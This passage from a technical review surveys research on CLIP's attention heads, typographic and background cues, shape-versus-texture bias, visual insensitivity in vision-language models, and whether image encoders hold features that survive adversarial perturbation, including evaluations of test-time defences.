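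The number of concepts a model encodes was a poor predictor of its robustness. Crabbé and colleagues used 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. They counted a concept as encoded if a single direction separated images with it from images without it, with an average precision of at least 0.9. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 encoded 702 concepts before fine-tuning and 555 after. The same architecture trained only on ImageNet encoded 635, more than the fine-tuned CLIP model, but was much less robust. In the revised paper, the researchers also found high counts in some of the non-robust models trained on captions, and they attributed the extra concepts to learning from language.

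In the smaller CLIP vision transformers, each direction encoded an average of 11 to 16 concepts, so removing a direction to suppress one concept would probably disturb others.

### Splitting CLIP's output into attention heads

A vision transformer can also be divided along the lines of its own machinery. Each of its layers contains several attention heads. A head gives each image patch a weight and adds a vector computed from the weighted patches to the summary vector. Since every layer adds to a running total, the final image vector is a sum of contributions from the heads and the other parts of the network. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to split up CLIP's scores. If $c_h$ is the contribution of head $h$ and $t_k$ is the vector for the name of class $k$, the class's score is proportional to

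$$t_k\cdot\Big(\sum_h c_h + r\Big) = \sum_h t_k\cdot c_h + t_k\cdot r,$$

where $r$ is everything that does not come from a head. Each head thus adds its own amount to each class's score. One head might favour "waterbird" because of the sea in the picture while another favours "landbird" because of the beak.

To find out which parts matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced a part's contribution with its average over many images, so that it no longer carried information about the particular image. Nearly all the direct effect on CLIP's answers came from the heads in the last four layers. They then labelled each of these heads with a procedure called TextSpan:

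1. Record the head's contribution for a large set of images.
2. Use CLIP's text network to turn 3,498 image descriptions, written by ChatGPT, into directions in the same space.
3. Pick the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's contributions.
4. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, and repeat.

The top descriptions for one attention head were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Other heads specialised in colours, counting, letters or geographic locations. When Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each head's output that could be expressed with 60 such descriptions, the large CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 72.8%. The descriptions therefore capture most of what these heads contribute to ImageNet classification, though many heads had no single clear role.

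The labels show what a head's output varies with, but not whether a particular answer depends on that output. To test this, Gandelsman and colleagues selected by hand the heads with location-related labels, replaced their contributions with averages, and ran CLIP zero-shot on Waterbirds. For comparison, they made five attempts at the same test with ten random heads and reported the best result.

| CLIP model | Worst group, location heads removed | Worst group, random heads removed | Worst group, unchanged |
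|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (smallest) | 57.5% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| ViT-L | 72.9% | 57.7% | 47.7% |
| ViT-H (largest) | 43.3% | 37.0% | 37.2% |

The 25-point gain for ViT-L is causal evidence that the location heads were outweighing information about the bird. The model must already have had that information, because neither its weights nor the class names changed. The random removals complicate this because they also produced a 10-point gain. That figure is the best of five attempts, so it overstates their typical effect, but with only two possible answers, removing almost anything may help the worst group by shifting the balance between them.

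The largest model stayed below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Background information may reach its output through other heads, or its zero-shot readout may have less information about the birds. Unclear labels are a less obvious explanation, since *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to six models and found the larger ones generally easier to interpret. The method also leaves indirect effects in place, so an early head can still pass background information to a later one.

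Attention heads can also be too coarse a unit. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) notes that CLIP's ResNet versions have few heads for the number of concepts they learn, so each head encodes several concepts. The paper therefore splits the heads' contributions further by neuron.

Removing location heads also requires knowing that location is the misleading cue. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, search for cues that nobody has named in advance. They remove an image's 196 patches one at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the correct class drops. They divide the average drop for patches outside the box around the object by the average drop for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 means the surroundings matter more than the object. On ImageNet, models with the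 same architecture relied on the surroundings to very different degrees depending on how they were trained. The test gives causal evidence about which parts of the input matter, but it doesn't identify the feature inside the model. It may also understate the influence of a background that fills many patches, since removing one leaves all the others.

### Switching off the heads that read text

Written words can mislead CLIP more than backgrounds do. In a typographic attack, somebody adds the name of the wrong class to an image, for example on a sticky note, and CLIP often answers with that class. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced this effect to a small number of attention heads.

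They began by adding wrong class names to images from 100 ImageNet classes and fitting linear probes to the summary vector at every layer. At the final layer, a probe identified the written word with over 99% accuracy in every CLIP model they tested. Information about the object built up gradually through the network, whereas information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half.

Hufe and colleagues then measured how much of each head's attention went to text, using 10,000 photographs with words added along the bottom. They switched off heads one by one, starting with those that attended most to text. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on the attacked images, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point. This required no training. As a simpler alternative, they ran a text detector on each image and blurred any text it found.

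| CLIP model | Heads switched off | No added text | Misleading text | Misleading text, heads off | Misleading text, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

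Switching off at most a tenth of the heads recovered between 60% and 73% of the accuracy lost to the misleading words. The features needed to recognise the object had mostly remained intact during the attack, but the words were overriding them. Hufe and colleagues found further causal evidence by shifting the same heads' attention between the summary vector and the image patches. The attack became weaker when the heads attended more to the summary vector and stronger when they attended more to the patches.

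The gains carried over to real sticky notes, where ViT-L's accuracy on one collection rose from 54.4% to 71.0%. They also carried over to a version of CLIP adapted to diagnose skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, misleading text cut that model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%.

One of their side experiments shows how a probe can mislead. A linear probe perfectly separated images with added text from the originals, but it classed many originals that contained real signs or labels as having no text, because it had learned the artificial look of the added words. The attention head most sensitive to text separated the two sets less well, but it was a better indicator of text in general because it also responded to watermarks and copyright tags in the originals.

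The method removes much of the model's ability to read text instead of teaching it when to use that ability. ViT-L's accuracy at recognising words in a standard reading test fell from 65.8% to 35.5%. Blurring the text protected all five models better, but it requires running a text detector on every image. Switching off the heads may also give less protection to systems that use CLIP's patch vectors, because it only keeps text out of the summary vector. Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around their defence. They argue that such attacks are not feasible because attackers cannot use gradients to optimise written text. However, an attacker could still try many words, fonts and positions.

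### Shape and texture

Image networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when it conflicts with shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether such networks still represent shape. They used 1,200 images that combine one of 16 object shapes with one of 16 textures from a different object, such as a knife with elephant skin. They recorded the networks' answers, then trained new classifiers on the networks' frozen activations.

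| Network | Own answer matches shape | Own answer matches texture | Shape decoded | Texture decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (an older network) | 16.4% | 41.8% | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.7% | 48.4% | 66.2% | 80.9% |

In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture, even though the network's answers favoured texture. In ResNet-50, texture was easier to decode, but decoding accuracy for shape was still far above the 6% expected from guessing. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found in *Shape or Texture* that networks learn most of their shape information in the first few passes through the training data and hold most of it in the last few layers. They also found that a network can encode an object's overall shape without encoding which pixels belong to the object.

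All of this evidence comes from decoding, and it probably overstates what a better readout could achieve. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only ResNet-50's last layer, which shifted its decisions towards shape much less than training the whole network did. Their test was harder than Hermann and colleagues', whose classifiers learned from the same kind of conflicting images they were tested on and chose among 16 shapes, while the retrained layer had to distinguish all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

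The preference for texture seems to come mainly from the training images. Networks trained directly on images whose shape and texture conflicted learned to classify them by shape at least as easily as by texture. Hermann and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with distorted colours, blur, noise and less severe cropping. The share of shape-based decisions rose from 19.5% to 62.2%. Accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Because retraining changed the whole network, these results don't show how much of the shift came from new shape features and how much from greater use of existing ones.

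Changing the prompt avoids that ambiguity. Vision-language models connect an image encoder to a language model, so they can answer written questions about an image. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that prompts mentioning shape or texture shifted these models' answers towards that cue without significantly affecting accuracy. Neutral prompts gave results close to the shape prompts'. For two of the models, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and InternVL-Chat 1.1, automatically generated prompts increased reliance on texture more than handwritten ones did. Only the prompt changed, so information about both cues must already be available when the model answers. This is stronger evidence of an available feature than a probe can give, because the answers come from the model's own readout.

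### Vision-language models that ignore visual evidence

Vision-language models can also fail to use what their encoders represent. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research suggesting that these models' trouble with basic shapes and simple visual arithmetic may begin in the language model, even when the encoder's representation is adequate. A model's behaviour alone can't show where such a failure starts. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on altered versions of classic visual illusions and found that many kept the same answer when the visual evidence changed. It lists possible causes, including tangled visual representations, low image resolution and a preference for answers that are common in text.

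Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, combined a probe with an intervention on the image. For a question such as whether there is a spoon in the picture, an automatic detector finds the spoon and the experimenter blurs it. If the model gives the possible next words probabilities $p$ for the original image and $q$ for the blurred one, its sensitivity is

$$\sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

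which is zero if the blur changes nothing. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of samples had a sensitivity below 0.05. For Qwen3-VL, one of the six models, blurring the whole image left only about 6% of samples below that level, so this model does use images in general.

Zhang then took 83 samples on which Qwen3-VL had barely reacted to the blurred region. Linear probes on the six models' encoders distinguished the blurred images from the originals with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' top answers changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang concludes that the encoders carry the information and the language models fail to use it.

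The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the reported numbers make it look. The probes detected blur rather than the answer to the question, and an encoder could register that part of an image is blurry without ever having represented the spoon. Zhang subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of about 0.66 to 0.71 for every model. But a probe that guessed at random would be 50% accurate, so even that probe would produce a gap of about 0.39 to 0.48.

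An unchanged answer is not necessarily a mistake, because the rest of the picture may be enough to answer the question, or the blurred object may still be recognisable. On a benchmark that asks whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL had an error rate of 10.5% on the fifth of samples where it was least sensitive and 0% on the fifth where it was most sensitive. On a benchmark of basic visual details, the least sensitive fifth instead had the lower error rate, at 15% compared with 25%. The link between low sensitivity and errors was strongest for the largest model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, on science questions. Its error rate was about four times as high on the least sensitive fifth as on the most sensitive fifth, though the test had only 46 questions.

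Some of the insensitivity may start in the encoders. The probes detected the blur with 86% to 91% accuracy on samples where the models reacted to it, compared with 72% to 79% on the insensitive ones. The encoders therefore represented the blur less clearly when the answers stayed the same. The models also tended to be insensitive on the same samples, even when their encoders differed. Zhang attributes this to similar pretraining, but it could also be that some questions are easy to answer without the blurred region.

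To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train probes to predict the correct answer to each question rather than the presence of blur. If those probes succeeded where the model failed, researchers could replace the encoder's output for one image with its output for another and check whether the model's answer changed to match. As a next step, Zhang proposes a similar intervention at the connection between the encoder and the language model.

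## Does an ordinary image encoder hold features that survive adversarial perturbation?

A better readout or a few disabled attention heads can recover much of the accuracy that CLIP loses to misleading words and backgrounds. Adversarial perturbations are harder to handle this way, because an attacker can compute a new perturbation for each new readout, while a background stays the same. The encoder therefore has to meet the strictest of the four conditions for containing a feature, decodability in the worst case.

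### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive on average, so that the feature correlates with the label. It is robust if some of this correlation remains under the worst perturbation within the limit:

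$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma\ >\ 0.$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training does not discourage such features, because it rewards only accuracy on unperturbed images.

Whether a feature is robust depends on how large a perturbation the attacker is allowed. In the two-feature example, the core feature $c$ has an average value of 1 in the direction of the correct label. If the attacker can shift it by 0.5, the average falls to 0.5 and the feature is still robust, but if the attacker can shift it by 2, the average falls to −1 and the feature is non-robust.

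Ilyas and colleagues argue that non-robust features are real patterns that help classify new images, even though people can't see them. To test this, they built new training sets from existing ones. The first contains mainly robust features:

1. Train a network adversarially, which means training it on perturbed images with their correct labels.
2. For each training image, pick another image at random as a starting point.
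3. Adjust the pixels of the starting image until the network's representation of it is close to its representation of the training image.
4. Give the adjusted image the training image's label.

The starting images are unrelated to the labels, so the features that predict the label in the new set should be mainly those the robust network represents. Ilyas and colleagues then trained new networks on this set in the ordinary way. These networks were accurate on the original test images and kept a good part of that accuracy under perturbation. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. Networks trained on the resulting images were accurate but had almost no robustness.

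For the other sets, they perturbed each image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to a different class, and labeled it as that class. To a person, a typical image looks like a dog labeled "cat". In one version, they chose the new class at random, so the visible content did not predict the label. In another, they gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, so the visible content predicted the wrong answer. They tested the resulting networks on ordinary, correctly labeled images.

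| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a nine-class version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. A network could therefore learn much of the task from patterns too faint for people to notice, even when the visible content indicated the wrong class.

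The experiments show that ordinary photographs contain both robust and non-robust features, and that ordinary training can produce a fairly robust network once the non-robust features are removed. They do not show that an ordinary encoder already holds the robust features, because the robust training set was made with an adversarially trained network, and that training supplied the information about which features to keep. The control, which used an ordinary network instead, is evidence against the idea. If that network's representation had contained strong robust features, adjusting unrelated images to match it should have copied those features into them. But the adjusted images still looked mostly like the images they had started as, so fairly subtle changes were enough to give one image nearly the same representation as another.

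Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned both halves of this account by training encoders without labels on the same kinds of constructed images. They divided each encoder's linear-probe accuracy by that of an encoder trained the same way on the original images. On a small version of ImageNet, non-robust features gave a ratio of 0.65 with ordinary supervised training but only 0.07 with contrastive learning. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same picture. Robust features gave 0.88 and 0.78, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. But they used a supervised network to make their non-robust images, so contrastive encoders may rely on different non-robust features.

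Training on the robust images also produced less robustness than it had seemed to. Li and colleagues tested the encoders with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks for measuring robust accuracy. The encoders trained without labels on the robust images were largely non-robust, and even the supervised classifier had only limited robustness to per-pixel perturbations. Removing non-robust features from the data therefore does not ensure that a network will encode the remaining features in a stable way.

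### What non-robust features respond to

A non-robust feature might respond to a coincidental pattern in the dataset, or to a small part of something meaningful, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested the second possibility in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They trained classifiers on images perturbed towards random classes, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the classifiers on images rebuilt from a robust network's representations, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifiers would have done no better than chance.

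On CIFAR-10, they scored 21% to 23% on these images, where guessing gives 10%. Some of that could come from robust features that leaked into the training labels. In the stricter version, where robust features pointed to the wrong class, accuracy was only 11% to 14%. On nine-class ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%, accuracy in the stricter version was 22% to 24%. The overlap is clear on ImageNet and slight on CIFAR-10. It means we can't always sort an encoder's features into meaningful, stable ones and meaningless, fragile ones, because an encoder may detect a real part of a dog in a way that a small perturbation disrupts.

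Non-robust features can also cause errors without an attack. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors to non-robust features.

### Interference between overlapping features

Another explanation places the weakness in how a network stores its features. A representation with 500 entries has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may need to represent thousands of features. It can do this by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with length 1, then reading feature $j$ from the representation gives

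$$v_j\cdot\sum_i a_i v_i \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The last sum is interference, which is usually small because most features are absent from any one image. But suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1. A perturbation that raises each of them by 0.05 changes the reading of $j$ by $100\times0.1\times0.05=0.5$, although none of those features has changed much.

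Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks where they could calculate the most damaging perturbation from the overlaps. A standard attack found perturbations almost parallel to the calculated ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the networks had enough dimensions to keep every class separate, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

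Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the readout. When that layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how a perturbation would affect the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. In a network without the narrow layer, it was 0.14, but it rose to 0.79 when a strong penalty on the size of the weights reduced the representation's effective dimensions. Overlap between class directions can therefore be a major cause of vulnerability in compressed networks, but it explained little in the less compressed ones. They claim only that interference is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not necessary.

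Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. In toy models that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only the effect of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changed as a result.

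The amount of superposition is probably not the main factor in adversarial vulnerability. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) measured how evenly activity is spread across a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to estimate how many features a layer effectively uses. Adversarial training reduced this number when the task was complex or the network was small, but increased it, while also improving robustness, when the task was simple and the network had ample capacity. Stevinson et al. and Gorton and Lewis both suggest that vulnerability depends on which features overlap as well as how many.

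If interference between features causes the vulnerability, an encoder may represent the right property and still lack a robust feature, because other features can alter the value that is read out. A new readout can use a direction that avoids some of the overlap with other features. It generally can't avoid all of it when there are more features than dimensions, so removing the rest requires changing the encoder.

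### How much a new readout can help

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a bound that relates the stability of a linear readout to that of the representation beneath it. Let $g(x)$ be the representation and $W_k$ the readout's weights for class $k$, so that the class's score is $f_k(x)=W_k\cdot g(x)$. A perturbation changes the gap between the scores of the predicted class $y$ and another class $j$ by

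$$(W_y-W_j)\cdot\big(g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big).$$

This change cannot be larger than the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together. The prediction is therefore safe if every allowed perturbation satisfies

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\ \le\ \min_{j\ne y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|}.$$

The left side is how far the perturbation moves the representation, and the right side is the distance from the representation to the nearest decision boundary. Multiplying all the weights by ten changes neither side, so a linear readout can't become more robust just by producing larger scores. Its boundaries have to lie where the classes are farther apart or where perturbations move the representation less, so the representation limits how robust the readout can be.

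The condition guarantees robustness where it holds, but a readout can still be robust where it fails, because a representation might move a long way parallel to the boundary without crossing it. A readout is certain to fail only when perturbations can give images from different classes the same representation. If the encoder represents a perturbed dog image and an ordinary cat image identically, no readout can classify both correctly.

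The two-feature example shows how this limits reweighting. If an attacker can shift the core feature by 2, the accuracy of a readout that uses only that feature falls from 84.1% to 15.9%. A larger weight magnifies the shift as much as the signal, and a negative weight gives the right answer in only 0.1% of cases under attack. Always giving the same answer would be better, at 50%. Even an attacker limited to a shift of 1 can reduce any readout of this feature, linear or not, to chance. Lowering $c$ by 1 when the label is $+1$ and raising it by 1 when the label is $-1$ gives both classes the same distribution. Balanced data overcame the misleading cue, but under this attack $c$ holds no information about the label, so no choice of data for the new readout can help.

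To see how the bound works in practice, Nern and colleagues froze two adversarially trained encoders, one trained on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and one on ImageNet, and fitted linear readouts for three new tasks. The sensitivity column shows how far, on average, the worst perturbation they found moved the representation. These distances are comparable only between rows with the same encoder.

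| Encoder trained on | New task | Sensitivity | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (Intel Image) | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
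| ImageNet | Scenes (Intel Image) | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the condition kept its label under attack, but so did many images that didn't meet it, so the bound is loose. An encoder trained to resist perturbations may also resist them only on images similar to those it trained on. The ImageNet encoder's sensitivity was 1.27 on ImageNet and 53.2 on small greyscale images of clothing, where its robust accuracy was zero.

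Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, froze a ResNet-18 with ordinary ImageNet pretraining and fitted a new last layer for each of seven tasks. A small perturbation reduced its accuracy from 78.5% to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.5% to 3.4% on photographs of pets. Under the same attack, fine-tuning the whole pretrained network gave only 1.3% and 15.7%, while networks trained from random weights reached 57.3% and 40.2%. The researchers also computed a single perturbation pattern on the pretrained network and applied it to networks trained for the new tasks. It greatly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but hardly affected those trained from scratch, which suggests that the fine-tuned networks had inherited their non-robust features from pretraining.

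These last layers were trained on unperturbed images, however, and such a layer can miss robustness that the encoder offers. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, showed this by replacing the last layer of adversarially trained networks with one fitted to ordinary images. For one CIFAR-10 network, ordinary accuracy rose from 59.3% to 67.7%, but robust accuracy fell from 22.9% to 8.7%. The encoder was frozen, so the new last layer accounted for the whole difference. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, robust accuracy fell less, from 38.9% to 34.5%. The 0.0% on CIFAR-10 is therefore strong evidence that ordinary probing doesn't find robust features in an ordinary encoder, but it doesn't prove that none exist. A better test would train the last layer against perturbations with the same encoder frozen.

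### Predictions from earlier layers

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) give the most direct suggestion that an ordinary network keeps usable information during an attack. They fitted a linear probe at every layer of a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Then they perturbed images to fool the network's final answer, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its full range. The final classification failed, but probe accuracy at most earlier layers fell only slightly. For example, when the network classified a perturbed dog as a car, most of its layers still represented the image as a dog. The probes gave more probability to the attacker's chosen class only in the last few layers.

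In a second experiment, they aimed the perturbation at one of the earlier probes instead. Accuracy dropped to zero at that layer but fell much less at distant layers. Attacks on early, middle and late layers each reduced accuracy mostly in the part of the network they targeted.

The second experiment shows why the first is not evidence of worst-case robustness. Let $\delta^*$ be the perturbation that does most harm to the final layer, and let $A_\ell$ be 1 if the probe at layer $\ell$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

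$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}A_\ell(x+\delta)\ \le\ A_\ell(x+\delta^*).$$

The first experiment measured the right side, while robust accuracy is the average of the left side. Accuracy under an attack aimed elsewhere is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, which can be zero, as it was for the probes that Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked directly. Similarly, in the two-feature example, an attack that changes only the cue leaves a core-only readout at 84.1%, but this does not measure how the readout would perform under an attack on the core feature.

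Fort and Lakshminarayanan recognised that a single layer would not be enough, so they built a defence that uses many layers, which they hoped would be much harder for an attacker to fool at once. The defence gives the network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts, and collects a prediction from each of many layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines the predictions by rescaling the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, and taking the third-highest score for each class, so one confidently wrong layer can't determine the answer. Under AutoAttack, their best versions without adversarial training had a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The best adversarially trained models they compared against scored 73.7% and 42.7%.

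They also found that perturbations computed against their model often looked like recognisable parts of the target class rather than noise. This seemed to support the result, since perturbations computed against adversarially trained models often look this way too.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence from its public code and tested it with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence.

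| Measurement | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Both tests used the same limit on the perturbation, and the original figures were higher because of gradient masking. Most attacks search for an error by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. Random noise and CrossMax made that direction unreliable, so the search often stopped before finding an existing error. Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random runs and computed perturbations on a version that replaced CrossMax with a plain average. They then tested these perturbations on the complete defence.

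A separate check had already cast doubt on the original evaluation. Zhang and colleagues modified the network so that every image was sure to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the evaluation on it. The evaluation passed this check only 60% of the time. The first version of their report had the opposite kind of error, a bug that allowed perturbations larger than the limit. Fort found the bug, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version.

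The remaining 11% and 14% come from only 100 test images per dataset, and a stronger attack could lower them further. They are also poor evidence about the original pretrained encoder, since the defence replaces the first layer and fine-tunes the network on noisy, multi-resolution images. The recognisable perturbations are not a reliable sign of robustness either. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also produced interpretable perturbations but had low robustness on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks.

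Randomness has also inflated the measured robustness of readouts on frozen encoders. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, a 2026 paper, re-examines a classifier head trained on the frozen features of a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. The head's reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.0%, but it fell to 17.3% when the evaluation averaged over the randomness. The paper also tests a linear probe with the noise held fixed, and concludes that diffusion features still need robust training to be competitive.

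## Can adversarial robustness be had without retraining, and how much retraining does it take?

A defence can leave the encoder frozen and instead change the image before it is encoded. This could undo an attack if a small further change produces an image that the encoder represents correctly. Several recent defences of CLIP work this way, with large reported gains, but in nearly all of their tests the attacker didn't know about the defence.

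### Pushing an attacked image away from its own representation

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, argue that frozen CLIP can defend itself. They added random noise $n$ to images and measured how far CLIP's image vector $f(x)$ moved, relative to its length:

$$\tau=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}.$$

Weak noise moved the vectors of attacked images unusually little, while strong noise moved them disproportionately far. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability". They suggest that the attack has already moved the image along the directions to which CLIP is most sensitive, and that random noise has only a tiny component in those directions. The argument is loose, because noise has an equally tiny component in those directions for clean images.

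Their defence, test-time counterattack (TTC), looks for a small change that moves the vector as far as possible from where it is now:

$$\delta_{\text{TTC}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\ \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|.$$

This requires neither a label nor any training. The full procedure is:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to each pixel and compute $\tau$.
2. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify it with only the noise added.
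3. Otherwise, adjust the noise in a few gradient steps that increase the distance.
4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving step $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{2j}$. With two steps, the last one gets 87% of the weight.

Xing and colleagues tested TTC on 16 datasets. An attack limited to 1/255 per pixel cut plain CLIP's average accuracy from 61.5% to 2.7%, and TTC raised it to 39.2%. With a limit of 4/255, TTC raised it from 0.1% to 20.6%. Random noise alone gave only 3.9% at the smaller limit, so the direction of TTC's change to the image matters. But small attacks are also easy to disrupt by other means. Averaging CLIP's predictions over flipped and cropped copies of the image gave 33.3% at 1/255, though with large differences between runs, and 7.8% at 4/255.

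Accuracy on clean images seems to fall only slightly on average, to 59.8% in the first setting and 56.0% in the second. On ImageNet, however, it fell from 59.7% to 49.4% in the first setting and 34.0% in the second. The drop was larger in the second setting because it used five counterattack steps instead of two. Choosing the number of steps this way assumes that the defender knows how large the attack is.

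### Attackers who don't know about the defence

In these tests the attacker had CLIP's weights but did not know about TTC. Xing and colleagues formulate an attack that accounts for the counterattack but report no results for it. TTC's scores are therefore upper limits on its robust accuracy, like the layer-ensemble defence's scores before its re-evaluation.

Four later defences build on TTC or respond to its weaknesses:

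- FPT-Noise, by Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPT-Noise*, compares how far the vector moves under weak and strong noise, uses the difference to set the strength of the counterattack, and then averages over flipped and cropped copies.
- CSR, by Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, blurs the image. Blurring changes an attacked image's vector much more than a clean one's. If the change is large, CSR adjusts the image so that its vector moves towards the blurred version's and away from the original's.
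- MAC, by Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, counterattacks the image and a slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled copy, then averages the two sets of scores.
- ReACT-CLIP, by Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, averages the vectors of ten noisy copies and moves the original vector towards that average and past it. It sets the amount of noise separately for each image.

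The table gives accuracy under gradient attacks at two limits. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the tests used different datasets and numbers of attack steps, and CSR's tests used a different version of CLIP. CSR's figure for 4/255 is an average calculated from its results on four groups of datasets.

| Defence | Datasets | Attacker knew of the defence | Accuracy at 1/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 |
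|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16 | No | 39.2% | 20.6% |
| FPT-Noise | 16 | No | 55.1% | – |
| CSR | 16 | No | 58.1% | 64.4% |
| MAC | 10 | No | – | 45.2% |
| MAC | 10 | Yes | – | 17.5% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 12 | No | 58.5% | 61.0% |

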